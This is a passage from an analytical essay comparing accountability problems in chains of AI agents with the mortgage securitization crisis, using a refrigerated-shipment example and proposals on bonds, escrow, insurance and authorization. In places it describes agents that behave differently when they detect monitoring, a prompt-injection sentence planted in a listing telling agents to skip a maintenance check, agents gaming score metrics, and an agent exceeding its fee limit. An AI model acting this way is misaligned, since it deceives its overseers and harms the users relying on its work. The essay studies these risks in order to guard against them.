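| The broker agent | Read the truck's maintenance log | $10 | 3 points | $333 | $200 |
| The carrier's agent | Have a mechanic test the cooling unit | $150 | 3 points | $5,000 | $2,600 |

Together the checks would cost $162 and save the laboratory $4,800 on average, yet no operator has a reason to make one. The mortgage chain had the same problem, but it looks easier to solve here. To have a reason to make the checks, the operators would have to bear losses of about $5,400 in total, or 9% of the value of the cargo. The three checks in the mortgage example together required 137.5% of the loss. The checks that software can make are cheap, and most of the 9% is for the mechanic.

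The main objection is that AI agents need not shirk. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, but developers may be able to design an agent's goals so that it doesn't shirk. Monitoring and enforcement would then be unnecessary. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) models the AI this way, with no interests of its own and no choice about effort.

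The operator still makes that choice by deciding which model to run and how much computing to buy. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the customer sees the quality of the result but neither of those decisions. Suppose a cheap model can reach 70% accuracy and a better one 90%, and an operator needs at least 5% of the work's value to run the first and 10% to run the second. Under the paper's formulas, the operator switches to the better model only when its share passes about 68%, because below that it earns more with the cheap one. A broker agent that never shirks can still miss the broken cooling unit because its operator chose the cheap model.

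### Hidden effort or a hidden decision rule

People who write a contract that rewards good results assume that the other side wants the reward. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, the economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents present a different problem, because what people can't see is the agent's decision rule rather than its effort.

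A mortgage lender and an investor may know different facts about a loan, but they understand the same descriptions of it. If the lender skipped a phone call, an auditor can find that out and understand what it means. An AI agent acquires its decision rule through training, and people may be unable to translate that rule into their own concepts. Monitoring then reveals less because the auditor can't interpret the records. Asking the agent doesn't solve this, since its explanation comes from the same opaque process. The agent also fails because its goal is incompletely specified, not because it is lazy, so a contract that penalizes laziness doesn't address the problem. Brunnermeier presents all this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

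Suppose the carrier's agent assigns the truck with the broken cooling unit. Its log might show that it read about the fault in the maintenance file and assigned the truck anyway. The operator would then know what the agent did, but not whether it would do the same with a different cargo.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar are more optimistic about the existing theory in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026). A supervising agent can't see everything in a subagent's working memory, can't interpret its parameters and usually doesn't see its reasoning. If the two agents' goals also conflict, moral hazard and adverse selection follow, and economists have spent decades designing remedies for both. But the paper illustrates those remedies with a human gold miner. A $100 bonus for a good find makes the miner work hard, which raises the employer's expected profit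 from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants the money, and it isn't clear that an AI agent would.

The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes a position between these two, arguing that AI agents raise familiar problems, including hidden information, unclear authority and the appointment of subagents, but that the usual remedies may not work. Fines and bonuses have little effect on an agent that doesn't value money, and a developer who made it value money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that agents often cause harm through incompetence, which bonuses don't correct.

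Much of this disagreement disappears if the contract is with the operator, who does want money and can replace a bad model. The contract also doesn't have to explain the agent's decisions, because a temperature recorder in the box gives the same reading whoever chose the truck. Brunnermeier's own example of aspirin supports this. Doctors relied on it for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, which they could do because its effects were stable and it didn't adapt to being tested. Some AI models, however, have behaved differently in experiments when they had signs that someone was monitoring them. The hidden decision rule therefore matters most when an agent adapts in this way or when nobody can measure the result of its work.

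### Pay by volume

The sourcing agent's operator earns a commission on every booking, say $90, whether or not the reagents arrive cold. New Century's loan production executives were paid in much the same way, for making loans regardless of their quality. Charging by the amount of text rewards long answers, and *Contracting for LLM Delegation* notes that it also rewards overthinking simple problems and secretly using a cheaper model.

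Pay by volume should discourage checks less in agent chains than it did in lending. A loan officer who spends an hour calling borrowers' employers has an hour less for the next loan, whereas an operator can run another copy of its agent and pay only for the computing. But acting on the result of a check is still expensive. If the maintenance log shows a fault and no other truck can reach Denver by Friday, turning down the booking costs the operator $90, just as turning away a borrower cost a mortgage broker the fee. Copying agents also removes a limit on growth, since the lender New Century had to recruit people to expand and an operator doesn't.

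An AI agent has no use for the commission, whereas a mortgage broker who wants the money might exaggerate a borrower's income without any encouragement from the lender. The operator's motive can still influence the agent through instructions or training. In Erlei and Meub's experiment, instructions strongly affected how often AI sellers cheated. Training an agent to complete as many bookings as possible has the same effect as a commission, even if the operator never mentions money.

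### Information thinned at each handoff

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for what a chain loses. If each handoff loses a fraction ε of what the user intended, the share lost after k handoffs is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If each handoff loses 3%, a chain loses about 14% over five handoffs and 26% over ten. The 3% is an assumption, and the formula also assumes that no agent restores what an earlier one lost. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each party in a chain can correct errors as well as add them. If every agent adds errors to 3% of sound orders but corrects half of the faulty orders it receives, the share of faulty orders levels off at under 6% as the chain grows.

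Neither calculation describes what went wrong with the shipment. The owner's remark about the earlier warming disappeared completely at the first handoff between agents, and later agents couldn't restore it because they had never received it.

The assistant could easily have prevented this loss by attaching the whole conversation to the order, since the remark was already text. A loan officer's impression of a borrower was often never written down. Hadfield and Koh argue more generally that people know more than they can tell, while artificial agents can pass on information almost instantly. This difference between the two kinds of chain seems to favor agents more than any other.

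But copying a statement doesn't make it credible. In Stein's example, head office ignored the loan officer's praise because every officer had a reason to praise his own borrowers. Copying the remark about the cargo to everyone solves the problem because the laboratory's owner has no reason to lie about it. But the carrier has a reason to describe its truck as sound, so a full copy of what its agent wrote proves little about the cooling unit.

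The parties may also refuse to share this information. The conversation could reveal the laboratory's research, and the maintenance log could reveal the carrier's other customers. The broker agent's operator has a direct reason to hide the carriers' offers, which would reveal its margin. It is also unsettled who is entitled to which information. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that hired it or also to the person at the start of the chain, who probably knows least about it.

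Records are often incomplete. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably let people trace an agent's important actions to a human, keep those actions within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. Subagents may have hidden instructions and separate memories, so the assistant's log might not show what information the carrier's agent had.

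### Measures that agents learn to satisfy

The sourcing agent chooses brokers by their customer scores. If customers give those scores on delivery, before anyone has tested the goods, a broker agent can earn top marks by delivering warm reagents on time. Brunnermeier gives a similar example from finance, in which a trading system must keep a risk measure below a limit, but the measure ignores how large the rarest losses could be. The system may find trades that look safe but could lose huge amounts. No intent to deceive is needed, because these trades meet the target the system was given.

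*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, presents an economic model of whether market prices would limit this behavior. Each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and raising a score that the firm's owner doesn't value. The agent cares about both profit and the score. When agents everywhere divert capacity to their scores, useful work becomes scarce and an extra unit of it earns more, which draws some capacity back. However, diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely. That loss would reduce profits but not scores, so the risk makes useful work less attractive. The economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

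When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is very weak evidence, since the values were guesses. The first effect also requires agents to care about profit, and profit to depend on real quality. Mortgage sellers cared about profit, but pools with hidden second mortgages sold for as much as others, so prices did not discourage sellers from hiding them.

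Failures show up sooner in agent chains than they did in mortgage lending. Suppose the sourcing agent books 500 chilled shipments a day and its brokers start gaming their scores, which raises the spoilage rate from 1% to 4%. If customers report spoiled goods promptly, the operator will see about 20 spoiled shipments on the first day instead of five, far too many to blame on chance. Detecting a similar change with Rajan and colleagues' default model took up to two years of payment data, by which time lenders had made millions more loans.

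Some failures would still take as long to appear as a mortgage default. Reagents that warmed slightly might look normal and then ruin an experiment six months later, and a security flaw in software can go unnoticed for years. Agents can also change faster than lenders did. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that an agent can change after a task is delegated to it. According to Brunnermeier, its behavior may shift with new instructions, retraining or the expectation of being watched. An operator could replace the model behind a broker agent overnight, and the agent would keep the old model's score.

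### False statements that nobody checks

Suppose the carrier's agent reports that the cooling unit works, and the broker agent repeats this to the sourcing agent. If the report is false, nobody in the chain loses more than a fee. Even an auditor may pass the mistake on, as in Arslan's experiment.

A lie in a mortgage file could mislead an underwriter, but an agent may also follow instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox that an agent may have permission to read and to which strangers can send instructions. A dishonest carrier could hide a sentence in its listing telling any agent that reads it to skip the maintenance check.

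Machines, however, can check far more than the outside reviewers who read small samples of loan files before 2008. If reading a maintenance log costs $10, a broker agent could read the logs for all of its next 1,000 shipments for $10,000, which on the earlier figures would prevent $1.8 million of losses. Brunnermeier doubts that checking will keep up, because AI makes both genuine and fake documents almost free to produce. Each document may still cost less to check than to create, but the volume could overwhelm the checkers.

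Many banks put loans into pools after reviewers had rejected them, so reviewing more loan files would not have fixed the mortgage market by itself. Likewise, a broker agent that reads every log is useful only if its operator is willing to lose bookings over what it finds.

### Bundles too complex to inspect

The proof about rigged derivatives is the least relevant part of the lending record. It applies only when a seller has many pools to rig, and the laboratory is buying one delivery. A broker agent could send its worst trucks to the customers least likely to complain, but that is ordinary adverse selection, which anyone with the full delivery records could look for. The proof might become relevant if companies sold contracts on bundles of agents' work, such as insurance that pays nothing until 50 of a customer's 1,000 shipments have spoiled.

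Agent chains are complicated in a more ordinary way. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that an agent may depend on a model, a data provider, a payment service and other agents, each of which uses software and cloud services that somebody else controls. The laboratory couldn't inspect all of these, but it doesn't have to, because it can put a cheap temperature recorder in the box. Investors in CDOs had no comparable check when they bought, because their returns depended on what thousands of borrowers would do over several years. A client who asks a chain of agents for a market forecast or complex software is closer to the investors' position.

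### One shock that hits every link

Falling house prices hurt careful and careless lenders at the same time. Agents may also share a weakness if many of them run on the same model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent could make the same mistakes, which then wouldn't average out.

Sharing a model weakens the protection that several checks seem to offer. Suppose the sourcing agent, the broker agent and the carrier's agent each check the truck for faults, and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given fault only 0.1% of the time. If they share a model and half of each agent's misses come from a blind spot in that model, all three will miss it about 5% of the time. The second and third checks then add little, though a customer would see that three agents had approved the truck.

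Operators face the same problem across shipments. If an operator handles 1,000 shipments a day and each has an independent 1% chance of spoiling, it will lose about ten a day and rarely more than 20. If instead a flaw in the shared model ruins every shipment on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but the operator loses $60 million at once. An operator with $5 million would go bankrupt and be unable to keep its promise to pay for spoiled goods when customers needed it most. The thin first-loss pieces and buy-back promises in lending failed in the same way.

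*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, proves a general version of this result. When agents share a model, adding more agents does not remove the risk that comes from the model itself. The paper also describes how an attack can make harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in their effects. In a worked example with illustrative numbers, expected losses are 2.1 times the figure calculated by treating these three factors as independent. Falling house prices similarly made mortgage defaults both more common and more expensive.

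Using different models helps, but may not be enough to stop agents from failing together. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that don't share a model can still do so if they rely more on one another under stress. The asset managers that Ashcraft and Schuermann describe bought subprime securities because their rivals had, so they too could have made the same mistake without sharing any software.

Nobody has measured how closely mistakes are correlated across real agent chains, and Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating such quantities is the main unsolved problem. A shared flaw in a model differs from a fall in house prices because a developer that discovers the flaw can correct it for every operator at once, and a careful operator can choose a checker based on a different model. Operators might not do this without pressure, since agents in Liu, Shang and Jin's market mostly traded with others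 based on the same model. The laboratory's owner, who bears the loss, may never learn which models were in the chain.

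## Proposals to make AI agents or their operators bear losses

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to make the operators of AI agents risk more than their own fees, and each resembles a remedy from mortgage lending. Collateral works like risk retention, and a signed obligation at each handoff works like representations and warranties. Making one operator pay for every failure further down the chain works like full recourse, the right to recover a loss from the seller whatever caused it. Insurers already sell cover for agents' mistakes, but the other proposals exist mostly as papers and test software.

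### How large a stake has to be

Suppose the laboratory sends a smaller batch, worth $10,000, through three links. Its assistant hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier's agent. The carrier's operator can run a $20 diagnostic test on the truck's cooling unit, which lowers the chance of spoilage from 3% to 1% and so reduces the average loss by $200. By the screening condition, the operator will pay for the test only if it bears at least 10% of the loss, or $1,000.

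| What the carrier's operator has at stake | What testing saves it per shipment | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of any loss | $10 | No |
| A $500 first-loss bond on one shipment | $10 | No |
| A $10,000 first-loss bond on 20 shipments | $137 | Yes |
| The full $10,000 | $200 | Yes |
| The full $10,000, but the operator has only $600 | $12 | No |

A 5% share is too small to make the carrier's operator test its truck, even if all three operators hold one, because the other two shares give it no added reason to test. A first-loss bond of the same size works no better for a single shipment that either arrives intact or spoils completely, since the operator loses $500 on a spoiled shipment under either arrangement.

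The bond works better when it covers many shipments. For 20 shipments, a bond of 5% of their total value is $10,000, which covers the first spoiled batch in full. If the operator tests every truck, the chance that at least one batch spoils falls from 46% to 18%. The tests cost $400 and save the operator about $2,740 on average. Full liability gives the operator the strongest reason to test, but only if the operator has the money to pay.

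### Full liability at one link

In a long chain, a user can't realistically audit a subcontractor's subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", which are points that the contracts set in advance. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. The rules would be stricter for irreversible actions, such as financial trades. Tomašev and colleagues put the liability on the agent, but in practice its operator would have to pay.

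If the firebreak is at the assistant, its operator owes the laboratory $10,000 when the reagents spoil, whoever was at fault. That operator has no access to the truck, but it could pay the carrier up to $200 to run the test, if it can confirm that the carrier ran it. It could also write a contract that passes at least $1,000 of any loss to the carrier.

Tomašev and colleagues describe such contracts for the ordinary links in a chain. Each operator compensates its customer and then claims from the subcontractor it hired. Mortgage buy-backs were meant to move losses back similarly, but often failed because lenders had gone bankrupt. With a firebreak, if a carrier goes bankrupt, the assistant's operator bears the loss instead of the laboratory. That gives the operator a reason to avoid carriers that can't pay, but it protects the laboratory only if the operator is solvent.

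Operators could avoid bearing many losses by having their agents ask a human for approval. Suppose the assistant asks the laboratory's owner to approve a carrier the owner has never heard of, and the owner clicks yes. The assistant's operator would then probably argue that the owner had accepted the risk. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who get too many requests approve them without thinking, and that a chain may include a human merely to take the blame. A request would be harder to approve without thinking if it stated the risk and the price of having the operator accept it.

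Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes making every agent that delegates a task liable for its subagent's violations. The subagent would also need its own certificate for that level of task, so a chain could take on only the tasks that its lowest-certified agent could do alone. Changing a model's weights or architecture would cancel its certificate, so a new model couldn't inherit the old one's score.

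Each level also caps the total penalties an agent can owe on its open contracts. The cap limits how much an operator can promise, but the operator still needs the money to pay. Baxi's design is a formal proposal, and it accepts only tasks whose results a machine can verify, so it would accept a limit of 8 °C but not "as cold as possible".

### Escrow, collateral and claims

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users. A third party holds the user's fee in escrow until an evaluator has compared the result with a signed agreement. Some jobs require the agent to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. For these, an underwriter can cover losses in return for a premium, and can demand collateral from the agent's operator.

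In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the agent sign an agreement with a $2 fee, which goes into escrow.
2. The underwriter offers cover for a premium of $0.20 and asks the agent's side for $1 in collateral.
3. Once the user has paid the premium and the collateral is locked, the agent receives the $10 and makes the exchange.
4. The agent submits the bank's receipt, and the evaluator decides whether to release the fee or refund it.
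5. If the exchange failed in a way the policy covers, the user files a claim, and the underwriter pays up to the policy's limit.

In the paper's simulation, the collateral absorbs losses first and the underwriter pays the rest, so the $1 of collateral is a 10% first-loss piece. Ten percent of the $10,000 shipment would be $1,000, just enough to make the cooling test worthwhile. US rules set one minimum stake for most securitizers, but an underwriter could demand more from riskier operators.

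The standard has wide exemptions. If an agent handles none of the user's money, the standard provides only escrow, so the operator risks only its fee. This could apply to the shipment, because the carrier holds goods rather than cash. Hua and colleagues say the standard could extend to other assets, but the details would depend on the case. Even when collateral is available, the operator can refuse to post it. The user can then sign an override and proceed without cover, and users in a hurry may do so often.

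Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When an underwriter with perfect risk estimates charged only the expected cost of claims, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. At double that price, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that missed every real risk sold the most cover, on 82% of jobs, because its premiums were low, and it finished $67,483 in debt.

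The simulation doesn't test whether collateral makes operators more careful, because it fixes each operator's failure rate. Collateral could prevent failures only by stopping some jobs. The simulation also doesn't test chains. The standard covers one job between one user and one provider, though each link could sign its own agreement and post its own collateral. If all three operators in the shipment posted 5%, they would tie up $1,500 and still leave the truck untested. A $1,000 bond from the carrier's operator alone would work better.

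Any such bond would be less effective if errors were discovered late. In a similar scheme described by Tomašev and colleagues, the operator posts a bond before starting work, and the customer has a fixed period in which to challenge the result by posting a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents settles it. An error found after that period affects only the agent's reputation.

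If the laboratory notices spoiled reagents before the period ends in only half of cases, the carrier's bond would have to be $2,000 instead of $1,000. Damage that appears in an experiment six months later would probably fall outside the period. Mortgage investors had six years to sue, and some still missed the deadline. A longer period would catch more failures but tie up the operator's money for longer.

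### A signed obligation at each handoff

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose that whenever one agent hires another, both sign a new statement of what the second agent must do. In their example, a company authorizes a logistics agent to book freight up to a maximum fee. The logistics agent hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier agent, and the carrier agent commits to a port slot that costs more than the maximum. Nobody can cancel the slot, the payment is valid, and the port has done what it agreed to do.

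In a system called RAILS, a separate verdict on each signed obligation would show where the fee limit was lost or ignored. Each agent has a reliability record that covers its own work and its choice of subcontractors. A broker agent that kept hiring careless carriers would get a worse record, and future customers could demand stronger evidence or more collateral from it.

Like a mortgage seller's representations and warranties, these obligations cover only what the parties wrote down. They would not cover the owner's remark about the earlier warming if the assistant left it out. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan exclude such cases from their guarantee and leave the parties to catch the mistake before signing.

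A reliability record may not be enough to keep operators careful, just as reputation was not enough to make New Century lend carefully. An operator could also abandon an agent with a bad record and register a new one. RAILS can order collateral to be forfeited, but it holds no money itself, so the injured party gets nothing unless somebody has already set funds aside.

The main advantage of RAILS over mortgage contracts is that it checks the work before payment is final. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine AI models as judges on 180 synthetic cases. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of defective work. The four models that approved no defective work also approved at most half of the legitimate work. RAILS approved no defective work on this evidence because its rules don't accept an agent's own report as proof. A carrier, for example,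 would have to supply stronger evidence, such as a signed reading from a temperature recorder.

In a separate simulation, the system approved no jobs when it required strong evidence for every job, and 40.7% when it required strong evidence only for larger sums. The code is public, but these tests involved no real transactions, and the legal force of a RAILS verdict would vary by country.

### Insurance that operators can already buy

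In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell began offering a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. The policy covers both the business's own losses and claims by others, for example when an agent exceeds its authorized scope, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that such losses can fall outside standard cyber and general liability policies as AI exclusions become more common. Other cyber insurers were already adapting their policies in August, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026).

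Insurance helps if an operator can't pay for a loss, but it also reduces what that operator has at stake. US regulators banned securitizers from hedging their stakes for this reason. Suppose the carrier's operator has a policy that pays everything above the first $500 of a loss. The cooling test would then save the operator only $10 on average, so it wouldn't pay $20 for the test. But the test would save the insurer $190 on average, so the insurer could require it or offer a discount of more than $10 to operators that run it.

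An insurer that did this would resemble the specialist buyers of first-loss pieces in commercial mortgage deals. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, is planning something similar. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it has raised $10 million and wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that relied on a yearly questionnaire would take on the loss without making the checks.

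In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers are poorly prepared for AI agents. Most of the risk from agents falls under older policies that don't mention it or charge for it. Claims data also goes out of date quickly because agents are changing so fast, and mortgage-default models fitted to older loans had the same problem. Trout and colleagues recommend testing agents directly, including with deliberate attacks, and think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if the industry shares data and standards. Trout works for a company that insures agents, so he has an interest in this market growing.

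Losses are hardest to insure when they happen together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to the same report, so a flaw in one model could lead to thousands of claims at once. The report advises insurers to exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. This would help keep insurers solvent, but it would leave customers without cover in the event most likely to bankrupt many operators.

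### Proving who authorized what

A customer who can claim the whole loss from the first operator doesn't need to know which link failed, but the operator does if it wants to recover the money, and so does anyone deciding whose collateral to take. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a typical gap in logging. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request, but not that A started the task or how B came to use the tool. The paper calls tracing responsibility through such chains a largely open problem.

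*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) found no standard in use for verifying authority across several handoffs. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting software access to an account, works well for one handoff but not for a chain. The paper also cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents use the same key, the log can't show which of them booked the truck. A sound system would let each handoff narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them. The carrier agent in the freight example then could not have exceeded the fee limit.

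Payment companies are working mainly on the first handoff, from the shopper to an agent. With Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the user signs limits and the agent then signs a purchase that must fall within them. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that in September Visa and Mastercard released further products for managing agent risks and were developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with Ant International. Two months later, banks were still discussing how to verify what shoppers had authorized. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed.

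Existing ways of disputing a payment don't cover every loss an agent can cause. A chargeback lets a card customer reverse a payment when, for example, the seller never delivers. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out that a chargeback doesn't help when an agent books a real hotel room for the wrong night, because the hotel did nothing wrong. Chargebacks aren't available when agents pay each other directly.

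Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework specifically for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract and liability law still applies to operators, but *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) argues that it can work only if people can identify who was responsible and there is money to pay a claim. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 for products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for work, so it would not cover the laboratory's reagents.

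*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests making the party best placed to prevent a problem liable for it. For the shipment, that would be the carrier's operator if the cooling unit failed, and the assistant's operator if the owner's remark went missing. The company providing an agent would also be responsible for failing to keep required logs. This is useful because an operator might otherwise benefit from keeping records too poor to be used against it.

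Werbach proposes a public register with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and the next level gives it a defined legal status with some protection from liability. Full registration requires someone to post a surety bond, which guarantees that money is available for claims. The liability protection is meant to attract operators, but it also reduces what they can lose, so the bond would have to be large enough to offset that reduction.

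### The cost to small operators

Bonds are easier for large operators to afford. A carrier with one truck would have to post a $1,000 bond on each $10,000 shipment before testing its cooling unit became worthwhile. A carrier with 100 such shipments could post a single $10,000 bond, or $100 per shipment. Testing all 100 trucks would cost $2,000 and lower the chance of losing that bond from 95% to 63%, saving the carrier about $3,200 on average. The large carrier would need a much bigger bond if a flaw in a shared model could spoil every shipment at once.

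Small operators could buy insurance or a surety bond instead of setting aside their own cash, but the insurer or guarantor would then have to check that they test their trucks, which also costs money. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan note that elaborate verification makes no sense for a $5 job, and suggest varying the level of verification with the amount at stake.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become "a luxury good", with poorer users relying on unchecked agents. They also expect agents competing on price and speed to skip expensive checks. They therefore call for a minimum level of reliability for every user, and for compulsory checks on tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. Such rules would stop careless operators from undercutting careful ones, but small operators, such as a carrier with one truck, would still find the fixed cost of complying harder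 to bear.
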